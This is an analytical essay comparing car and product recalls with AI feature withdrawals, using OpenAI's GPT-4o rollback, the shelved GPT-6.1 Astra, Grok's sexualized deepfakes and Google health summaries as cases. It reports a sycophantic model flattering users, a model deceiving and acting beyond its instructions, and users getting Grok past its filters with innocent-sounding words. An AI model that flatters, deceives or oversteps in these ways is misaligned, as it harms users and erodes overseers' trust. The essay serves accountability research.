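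Suppose a firm sells 10,000 cars a month and makes $3,000 on each. Repairs and compensation would cost $500 per car, and a recall would reduce monthly sales by 20%. If the firm waits a month, it keeps $6 million in profit from 2,000 sales but adds $5 million in recall costs. It gains from waiting unless the expected penalty exceeds $1 million. If a recall would reduce sales by only 5%, waiting would keep $1.5 million in profit and still add $5 million in costs, so the firm would do better to recall at once.

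In the model, a firm will consider delaying a recall under three conditions: it notices the defect early in the product's life, when more future sales are at stake; news of a recall would hurt sales badly; and the profit on each unit is high relative to the cost of recalling it. *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle*, which develops a similar model, found that only recalls early in a product's life significantly affected its later sales.

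According to *Before It's Too Late*, a firm that would delay a recall anyway also puts less effort into investigating the defect, because a quick answer has little value if the firm doesn't intend to act on it. It puts in even less effort if the defect is likely to require a recall. Noticing a defect earlier therefore doesn't always lead to an earlier recall. If a penalty runs from the end of the investigation, the firm can also reduce it by prolonging the investigation.

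The researchers found support for the model's implications in car industry data. Such data can show that delays are longer where waiting is more profitable, but not that a particular firm delayed for profit. The model also doesn't predict that every firm will delay.

A hosted AI feature costs almost nothing to repair, so repair costs do little to discourage waiting. In the model, a firm has a strong reason to wait if the feature earns a lot and liability is uncertain, but hardly any if it can replace the feature with an earlier version that customers like almost as much.

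### How managers and boards decide

Managers may not make recall decisions the way the firm in the model does. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) ran an experiment in which managers from medical device companies decided whether to recall a defective device. As Astvansh and colleagues summarize it, the managers considered how well they understood the root cause and whether doctors could detect the defect before using the device on a patient.

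Managers may feel justified in waiting if they don't know the cause, and so can't be sure which devices have the defect, or if they trust doctors to catch it. The same reasoning would be riskier with AI, because developers often can't identify the root cause of a model's behavior and chatbot users are a poor safeguard against convincing false answers.

The makeup of a company's board may also affect how long it waits. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied medical device recalls and found that companies with women on their boards recalled devices with life-threatening defects sooner and also acted faster on minor defects. This is a correlation, and companies that appoint women as directors may differ in other ways that affect recalls.

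### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Most of the sequence of events can be reconstructed from two accounts that OpenAI published.

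OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

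OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well on standard test questions. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call."

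Arranged like a carmaker's chronology, the events run as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Some expert testers report that the model feels off; OpenAI decides to release it |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended and, late that night, changes its written instructions to reduce the problem |
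| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second account, including the testers' doubts |

OpenAI made its first correction three days after the release began and started the rollback after four. The delay was longer if counted from the testers' doubts, but OpenAI didn't say when those arose. It is debatable whether the doubts count as awareness of the defect, since the testers hadn't identified it. But carmakers' chronologies sometimes begin with equally thin evidence. One from BMW starts with the failure of a single brake disc during driving at a factory, 16 days before the company decided on a recall.

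Four days is very fast compared with a car recall, but a fault in ChatGPT also reaches people much faster. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put weekly users at 500 million, about 17 times the number of vehicles that manufacturers recalled in the United States in all of 2025. Not all of those people would have used the new version or received a harmful answer, but the comparison shows why days alone are a poor measure of how much harm a delay allows.

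The speed fits the cost explanation, since OpenAI had an earlier version ready and could remove the update without taking ChatGPT away from anyone or giving up much revenue. It also rolled back the update first and worked on finding the root cause afterward. The rollback may not have removed all the flattery, because OpenAI was already concerned about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update.

In the first account, the company blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had criticized that account as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer one, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service outage.

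In that second account, OpenAI promised several changes to its checks. Its safety tests could already block a release, but they dealt mostly with users who set out to cause harm. Tests for deception and for made-up facts mainly tracked progress. From then on, OpenAI said, problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results were good. The company also said it would:

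- test for sycophancy before each release
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates early
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations

### A model that OpenAI did not release

By September 2026, OpenAI's safeguards included an alignment test that could block a model even from use inside the company, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

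In both cases, OpenAI had a model that was attractive in some respects but showed signs of bad behavior before release. It released the model in 2025 but not the one in 2026. The promised changes may partly explain this, but the evidence also differed. Testers in 2025 felt uneasy about a chatbot's tone, while in 2026 the company had found deception in a model meant to work with less supervision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people expected the model to improve most at handling tasks without human help.

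OpenAI had also become more cautious that summer. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted one of them on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that its competitor Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release the model, but the coming share sale may have made a public failure more damaging.

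Shelving the model probably also hurt OpenAI's business less than it seems, because customers already had new models to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models the week before the cancellation.

*I Don’t “Recall”* models the general choice between testing a new product thoroughly and releasing it quickly. Testing delays the launch, while skipping it may put a firm ahead of its rivals but risks a recall and a damaged reputation. The model assumes that tested products have no defects. The GPT-4o update shows why that assumption doesn't hold for AI. OpenAI spent time testing the update and still released a faulty model, because it had no test for that fault and discounted the people who sensed it.

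Stopping a model before release prevents any harm to the public, but companies can easily keep the decision quiet. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many other models they have shelved, or how many they released despite similar results.

### The missing dates

Most AI firms aren't legally required to file a chronology when they withdraw a feature, so nobody can calculate an average time to recall for AI. But journalists can usually establish when a feature launched and when it disappeared.

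The more important dates are internal: when an employee or user first reported the harm, when a manager heard of it, and when the firm decided to act. Without them, researchers can't distinguish a firm that acted the day after it learned of a problem from one that had known since before the launch. They also can't test whether AI firms time their withdrawals to follow a competitor's.

Newer rules on advanced AI are aimed at much larger dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the European Union's requirements and also addresses a California law on advanced AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An update that flattered people for a few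 days would be very unlikely to qualify. Outsiders know that testers had doubts before the release only because OpenAI chose to publish a second account.

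## How much of the harm a withdrawal removes

Car recalls typically leave about a third of the vehicles they cover unrepaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun from 2012 to 2022 with at least five quarters of reports from the manufacturer. GAO's *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011), by the auditors who work for Congress, cited a similar earlier estimate from NHTSA that about 70% of recalled vehicles were fixed within 18 months.

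### Why recalled cars go unrepaired

Age is the main reason recalled vehicles go unrepaired. Completion rates are around 87% for vehicles up to three years old and fall as vehicles get older. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them. Older cars change hands, and their owners mostly use independent garages, which don't have to check for recalls.

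Recall letters often don't reach the vehicle's owner. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owners or addresses each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Canvassers who went door to door in one pilot study found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong.

Owners who do get the recall letter may not understand or believe it. In interviews about Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal into the car, many owners thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate. Others took the letter for a scam or a sales pitch. In GAO's focus groups, car owners said they would be more likely to respond if the letter gave their vehicle's identification number and made clear how severe the defect was. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners named inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair,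 which is free but leaves a family with one car without it for a day.

Some methods work much better than a letter from the manufacturer. Most of NHTSA's examples come from the Takata recalls.

| Method | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Letters from state motor vehicle departments | Repair rates two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone |
| Emails to about 37,000 toll-account holders in Virginia | Completion rates eight to ten times those of other outreach |
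| Notices sent jointly with an insurer | Completion rate 350% higher than the manufacturer's usual notices |
| Repairs at a car auction site | About 90% of the cars with open recalls traded there |
| Australia's ban on registering unrepaired cars | 99.9% completion |

The multiples are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since eight times a 1% response is only 8%. The Australian figure is more impressive, but NHTSA warns that a registration ban burdens poorer households most, which tend to own the older cars.

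The completion rate also differs from reach. Some unrepaired cars are no longer on the road, so if owners have 66 of 100 recalled cars repaired and scrap another 14, the recall has fixed 77% of the cars still in use. But a recall may not cover all the defective cars. If it covers only a quarter of them and owners have 66% of those repaired, it has fixed about one defective car in six.

### How the Takata recalls grew

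Takata supplied airbag inflators to many carmakers. The inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn so violently that it bursts the metal housing. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008. Takata blamed manufacturing errors in particular batches, so the early recalls covered only cars thought to contain those batches. Honda widened its recall several times, and in 2013 other carmakers, including Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW, recalled cars too.

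In 2014 carmakers began recalling vehicles with Takata airbags in the most humid places, such as Florida, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Starting there was defensible, because the danger was greatest there and replacement parts were scarce. But people drive and sell cars across state lines, and inflators could also burst elsewhere. That November, NHTSA called for a national recall of the driver's airbags. Takata refused at first, then agreed in May 2015 to a national recall of nearly 34 million vehicles. After an expansion in 2016, the recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

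Even with a 100% completion rate, the first recall of Takata airbags in 2008 would have fixed only a tiny fraction of the airbags that Takata eventually had to replace, although many of those were made later. The early recalls were narrow largely because the diagnosis was narrow, and an AI firm can make the same mistake if it blames a few bad users for a fault in its model.

### A formula for the harm that remains

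With an AI feature, reach also depends on how many blocked users switch to another access route. The formula below is only an illustration and does not come from the research on recalls. Let *s* be the share of the harm that comes through a given route, and *b* the share of harmful requests that the firm blocks on that route. Let *d* be the share of all blocked requests that users successfully take to an open route. The share of the harm that remains is

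Σ *s*(1 − *b*) + *d* × Σ *sb*

The first term is the harm the firm never blocked, and the second is the harm it blocked on one route that then occurred through another.

Suppose 60% of the harm comes through a button on a social network, 25% through an app and 15% through a programming interface. The firm blocks 90% of harmful requests made through the button and none made elsewhere. That blocks 54% of the harm (90% of 60%) and leaves 46%. If half of the blocked requests move to the app or the programming interface, 27% of the original harm returns. The total remaining is then 73%, so a 90% block on the main route removes only 27% of the harm.

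A weaker block on every route can remove more harm than a stronger block on only some of them. If the firm blocks 60% of harmful requests on all three routes, and half of the blocked requests still succeed elsewhere, it removes 30% of the harm. The real figure would probably be higher, because requests that move to another of these routes would be filtered again.

The formula treats all harmful requests as equally bad unless the shares are weighted by severity. A fake nude posted in public may hurt its subject more than one that a stranger keeps on a phone. Outsiders rarely know *d*, but a firm can estimate it by checking whether accounts it blocked on one route turn up on another.

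### Grok's sexualized images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had several access routes when users began creating sexualized images of real people with it in late 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes three:

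- the @Grok account on the social network X, which replies in public threads
- a Grok chatbot built into X, whose images others can see only if the user shares a link
- a separate Grok app and website, where images are also private unless the user shares a link

xAI also sells developers access through a programming interface.

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter a picture, then download it or post it on X. Within days, people were asking @Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Some got past Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss."

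Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok made vary with what was counted. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated about 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour in 24 hours of @Grok's posts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The Canadian investigators took no position on the exact number.

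X and xAI said they learned of the problem on December 28 and immediately began searching for offending images. Their first technical restrictions came on January 8, which the investigators called "insufficient and untimely." At the rate Oh measured, @Grok would have posted nearly 1.8 million such images in the eleven days between.

### The limit to paying users

On January 9, 2026, Grok announced on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. xAI later told the Canadian investigators that on January 8 it had stopped free users from making images through the @Grok account and blocked the account from answering requests for sexualized images of real people.

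xAI said it limited the tool to subscribers so that people who abused the @Grok account "can be held accountable." X said it suspended repeat or serious offenders and reported some of them to the police.

Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), told Nolan that users could give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that offenders are identified only after the image exists, which doesn't change what the model will make. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service."

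The limit was based on the assumption that abusers were few and could be traced. xAI had assumed the same in its earlier privacy assessment, which relied on tying misuse to individual accounts and shutting them down. The Canadian investigators noted that xAI had rated the risk as "low" and had not considered that many users might make such images.

The limit also left people who didn't pay with other ways to make or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription on January 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Quartz reported that nonpaying users could still edit images on X itself.

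Even so, the public flow of images seems to have dropped quickly. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1 and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse*. If Grok was also making fewer images overall, the number of such images fell even more than the shares suggest. The timing suggests that the changes of January 8 and 9 caused the drop, but the payment limit and the block on @Grok came together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Some users may also have lost interest or feared being reported.

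### The wider block in mid-January

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation. That evening, X said it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for both paying and free users.

X also said it would stop users of the @Grok account and the chatbot inside X from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The protection therefore depended on local law, even though the photograph, the person in it and the harm might be in a different country from the user.

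The quoted rules covered Grok only on X. xAI told the Canadian investigators that on January 14 it also applied the block on sexualized images to Grok's separate app and website. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through the "Edit Image" button and on Grok's app and website, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. The payment limit therefore covered only part of the service. A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis, but this doesn't prove that the new block had failed, because the rules concerned pictures of real people.

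### What testers found afterward

The most systematic published test came from the news agency Reuters. After X announced its restrictions, nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests, and it kept producing sexualized images even when they said the person had not consented, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In a summary of the counts by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and complied with 29 of 43 (67%) five days later. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. With so few requests, the drop between rounds could easily be due to chance.

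Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. That suggests a competent filter could have caught them, so the general difficulty of controlling AI models doesn't explain the failure.

Results differed sharply by route.

| Route | What testers found after the January restrictions |
|---|---|
| @Grok account, in public | No longer the same flood of sexualized images |
| Chatbot inside X | Still undressed men |
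| "Edit Image" button on X | Still open to free users on January 15 |
| Separate app and website | Still open to free users on January 15; still undressed men |

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported the first result and also covered the Reuters test. The findings about men come from a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded pictures of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Grok did so for free, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. AI Forensics and WIRED also found that Grok's website and app could make far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity. Months later, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualized images or videos, some made without the subject's consent, Social Media Today reported.

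In March 2026, X told the Canadian investigators that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The investigators replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. xAI gave them no figures for the separate app and website. X's figure is also hard to reconcile with the much steeper fall that AI Forensics found. The two sources may be measuring different things, since a bikini picture counts as minimal clothing in AI Forensics' results but may not break X's rules.

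X's figure allows a rough estimate of how much harm the restrictions removed. If X accounted for 80% of the harm, and violations there fell by half while nothing changed on the app and website, the restrictions removed 40% of the total. The estimate would be lower if some users moved from X to the app, and higher if X's share was larger or the app really did improve.

On this evidence, the January measures were not adequate, because the company left ways around them and had not shown that its fixes worked. Whether they were cosmetic depends on which harm is measured. Far fewer people were probably humiliated by fake nudes posted under their own photos. The number of such images made privately may have changed far less, and critics are least likely to see those images.

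### What regulators had decided by December 2026

The Canadian privacy commissioner was the first to reach findings, on June 11. The commissioner found that X and xAI had used people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they made, but the commissioner's office rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business.

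The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator, Grok Imagine, on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that new measures made this unnecessary. They had improved their detection of requests to remove clothing and stopped free users from making images in the main image section of the app and website. They did agree to yearly outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards worked. The office judged that the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards worked and left the complaint unresolved. The commissioner can't fine a company or order it to comply, and the office used the case to ask for both powers.

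Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. On February 3, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Like the January restrictions, the British case therefore covered X but largely excluded xAI's separate app and website. Ofcom planned its own tests of X and of Grok on X for February and March. By October 14, it had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and had made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

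The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle questioned whether new rules would help if the EU did not enforce its existing ones.

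Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company, SpaceX, on November 23. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia also says people could still make abusive images after the payment limit took effect. X replied that users had deliberately evaded its protections and that it had since tightened them. Neither court had ruled by early December.

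Eleven months after the payment limit, none of these five cases had produced a fine or an order to withdraw the tool. The companies changed Grok themselves, under pressure from critics and from investigations that were still open.

### Health searches that lost their AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that some gave misleading health information. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests, for example, returned a list of numbers with little context, although normal values vary with factors such as age and sex. A person with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude their results were fine.

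Google then removed the summaries for two of these searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. The Guardian found that variants such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries. When TechCrunch tried the variants later the same day, they no longer produced summaries, but Google still offered to answer the question in its separate AI Mode. Google said it did not comment on individual removals.

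This withdrawal didn't cover other wordings of the request or other routes to an answer. Google removed the summaries for the two searches a journalist had published, but patients can ask about the same test in dozens of ways. Blocking a phrase is quick but doesn't change the model's tendency to give such answers. Google also said it makes broader improvements when summaries lack context. Those could help with searches nobody has reported, but outsiders can't easily see whether they do.

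### Checks that outsiders can run

A journalist or researcher can learn a good deal about a withdrawal without the firm's help. They can start by listing every route to the capability, including buttons in other products and the programming interface. They should then test each route with free and paid accounts, and from more than one country if the firm has restricted access by country. A tester who looked only at the public @Grok account would have concluded that the January changes to Grok had largely worked.

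On each route, the tester then repeats the requests that caused the original harm. One attempt isn't enough, because a model can refuse a request and then accept it a minute later. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok. Even if 50 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Giving the same requests to rival systems, as Reuters did, shows whether a better result was possible.

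The tester also needs to vary the wording and the subject. Google's liver summaries reappeared when searches used abbreviations, and The Verge found a gap by testing pictures of a man. The tester should keep some variants unpublished so that the firm can't block those exact phrases and appear to have solved the problem.

A second round of testing after some weeks shows whether the fix has lasted. In the meantime, firms adjust their filters, release new models and sometimes restore what they removed, while users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Reuters' two rounds were only five days apart, too close together to show much about this. WIRED's review months later showed more about whether the problem had lasted, though it didn't repeat the same test.

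Researchers can't run these tests for every harm. In most countries, it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test a tool. The tests also show what a tool can still do, but not how often people use it that way. Researchers need samples of real output to measure that, such as the posts AI Forensics collected from X, or figures from the firm. Most of what people make on Grok's app and website is private, so the quarterly statistics that xAI promised the Canadian commissioner may be the only way to find out how much of the harm there has stopped.

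## What investors, customers and rivals do

Investors and customers, like regulators, can make a firm lose money on a harmful product. Investors may sell the firm's shares when they learn of a defect, and customers may switch to a competitor. If those losses are large and predictable, the firm has a reason to make safe products even when no regulator is watching. But if announcing a recall causes the losses, the firm also has a reason to keep quiet about the defect.

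### How an event study works

Researchers measure investors' reaction to news with an event study, which compares a firm's share price after the news with the price they would have expected without it. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) describe the usual method in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. The analyst uses a regression on past data to estimate how the firm's shares tend to move with the market and with its industry, then applies that relationship to the day of the news to predict the return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over several days.

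Suppose that over the previous few months a carmaker's shares followed the rule

predicted return = 0.01% + 1.2 × market return

On the day of a recall, the market falls 0.5%, so the predicted return is −0.59%. The shares fall 2%, which makes the abnormal return −1.41%. The next day the market rises 0.3%, so the predicted return is 0.37%. The shares rise 0.6%, which makes the abnormal return +0.23%. The cumulative abnormal return is −1.18%, or about $354 million for a firm worth $30 billion.

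After a single recall, a two-day loss of 1.18% could easily be noise. If the shares typically stray from the prediction by 1.5% a day, they stray by about 2.1% over two days. Averaging over 100 unrelated recalls reduces the noise to about 0.2 percentage points.

The method also measures only the part of the news that surprises investors. If a recall will cost a firm 5% of its value and investors already think a recall is 40% likely, the announcement lowers the share price by only 3%. Competitors' share prices can also distort the result, a problem Johannesson and colleagues raise for shareholder lawsuits over AI. If bad news lowers an AI company's shares by 3% and its competitors' by 1%, an analyst who uses those competitors as the benchmark may put the loss at only 2%.

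### How far share prices fall

Most studies find that a recall lowers the firm's share price, but their estimates vary widely. A review of marketing research by Astvansh and colleagues gives a range of losses from 0.24% to 17.36%, though its appendix includes one study with a slightly smaller loss. Some studies found no reliable effect, and one study of food recalls reported a gain of 6.06%.

| Recalls studied | Days covered | Average abnormal return |
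|---|---|---|
| 612 vehicle recalls, 2009–2019 | Two days before the recall to the day itself | −0.22% |
| 55 car recalls, 2005–2012 | The day before and the day itself | −0.37% |
| 94 recalls of drugs, appliances, food and toys, 2010–2012 | The day before to the day after | −0.45% |
| 105 car recalls, 2005–2012 | The day itself and the day after | −0.89% |

The loss of 17.36% comes from a study of one crisis, over Firestone tires and the Ford Explorer, so it is a poor guide to ordinary recalls. Even among similar studies, results depend on which recalls and days are included. The two studies of car recalls from 2005 to 2012 covered much the same manufacturers, but one average is more than twice the other.

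The loss also depends on the firm's size. A defect that destroys a tenth of a product's value costs a firm 10% of its value if it sells nothing else, but only 0.5% if it sells 20 equally valuable products. Publicity can also increase the loss. In the study of 105 car recalls, investors reacted more strongly to recalls with more publicity, while the number of cars recalled made no difference.

### Do investors punish more than the direct cost?

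*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders lost far more from recalls than the direct cost of repairs, refunds and discarded stock. The online appendix to *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) summarizes the results. Drug recalls from 1974 to 1982 reduced firms' value by 12 times the direct cost. For 116 car recalls from 1967 to 1981, shareholders lost less than 1% before 1975 and more than 2% afterward.

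At that multiple, a drug recall with direct costs of $50 million would reduce a firm's value by $600 million. The other $550 million would represent lawsuits, fines, lost sales and a damaged reputation. Jovanovic cautions that a significant share of the drug cases involved fines, so reputation can't account for all of the excess. Jarrell and Peltzman had no estimates of direct costs for the car recalls, which makes the same comparison harder for cars.

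Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls that Jarrell and Peltzman had studied. When a firm makes two recalls a few days apart, either could have caused a fall in its share price, so they reclassified some of the data and dropped recalls that overlapped with others. This cut the sample from 63 recalls to 29, according to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis by Stephan (2018). The average loss over 11 days shrank from 2.48% to 0.31%, and the smaller loss could be due to chance. The losses Jarrell and Peltzman had found at competing carmakers also disappeared.

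The reanalysis addressed a real flaw, but 29 recalls are too few to rule out a moderate loss. If carmakers' daily share returns typically differ from the prediction by 1.5 percentage points, the average 11-day difference across 29 recalls has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. A true loss of 2% would be consistent with the reanalysis's result.

In larger samples, the usual loss for carmakers appears to be small. Barber and Darrough (1996) studied 573 recalls in the United States and found average losses of 0.32% for American carmakers and 0.69% for Japanese ones, according to Jovanovic's summary. Rupp (2004) found no significant effect in 592 recalls. Stephan found none in 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each, and suggests that investors now expect recalls and allow for them in the share price.

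### Whether the losses deter

Managers also have to expect a loss before it can influence them. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examined 91 major car recalls that The Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the year before. Share prices fell but recovered most of the loss about a week later. Lasting losses occurred mainly in 1977 and 1978, when NHTSA enforced the rules vigorously, and at Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable.

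Most managers see only a few recalls, so they may learn little from an average. Bromiley and Marcus mention a Ford finance officer who noticed that Ford's shares fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a case over the Ford Pinto. The shares had risen after Ford announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. The officer concluded that the stock market was an unreliable measure of performance.

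Bromiley and Marcus add that the loss has to be multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a carmaker saves $40 million by skipping a safer design, but has a 20% chance of a recall that would lose it $150 million. The expected loss is $30 million, so the cheaper design still pays. Doubling the chance of a recall would reverse the decision, even if investors reacted the same way.

Even the large losses Jarrell and Peltzman found may be too small to give firms the right incentives. In Jovanovic's model, buyers can't judge quality in advance, and they learn from a recall that the firm has made too little effort. The price the firm can charge drops, then recovers slowly until the next recall. Jovanovic estimated that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of transportation equipment firms, and that consumers got only 26% of the benefit they would have got had firms made the ideal effort.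 The ideal policy in the model is a heavy tax on recalls with a subsidy for production.

The estimate depends partly on the multiple of 12, which came from drugs rather than vehicles. The model also assumes that every defect becomes public and that firms must compensate buyers in full. Real firms can delay recalls, and a tax on recalls would give them another reason to do so.

### When acting early looks worse

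A firm that recalls a product before any safety incident is reported may lose more on the stock market than one that waits. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied 153 recalls of consumer goods in the United States from 1996 to 2007. They called a recall proactive if the firm announced it before any report of a safety incident, and passive otherwise. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.59% for proactive recalls and +0.10% for passive ones. Only the loss after proactive recalls was statistically significant. They suggest that investors take an early recall as a sign that the firm expects substantial losses.

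Timing may also explain the difference. By the time a firm makes a passive recall, investors may have read about the injuries and already marked down the shares. The announcement then contains less news, and an event study that starts that day misses the earlier fall. To compare the full cost of the two approaches, researchers would have to measure share losses for passive recalls from the first report of harm.

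Results for cars also suggest that waiting is risky. In the study of 105 recalls, investors reacted worse when NHTSA had initiated the recall than when the manufacturer had. In the study of 612 recalls, a longer investigation by the regulator made the loss greater. However, neither comparison separates recalls made before anyone was hurt from those made after.

Investors and customers may also want different things. Kumar and colleagues, who found a declining benefit from recalling after competitors, also found that the first firm in an industry to recall had a sales advantage. A long delay between notifying the regulator and telling owners that a solution was ready hurt firms. An AI firm that pauses a feature may likewise lose customers if it takes months to release a working version.

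### The toy recalls of 2007

Sales figures show customers' reactions more directly than share prices do. In 2007, parents in the United States learned that many toys, almost all of them from China, contained dangerous amounts of lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, counted 212 recalls of toys and other children's products that year and examined how sales changed.

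In their longer 2009 working paper, which counted 276 recalls, Freedman and colleagues compared Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys across several years. Other things being equal, a manufacturer sold about 30% fewer toys of the types involved in its recalls. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% fewer toys than in 2005. The lost sales were of toys that had not been recalled, because stores had already removed the recalled toys, 78% of which were no longer on sale when the recall came.

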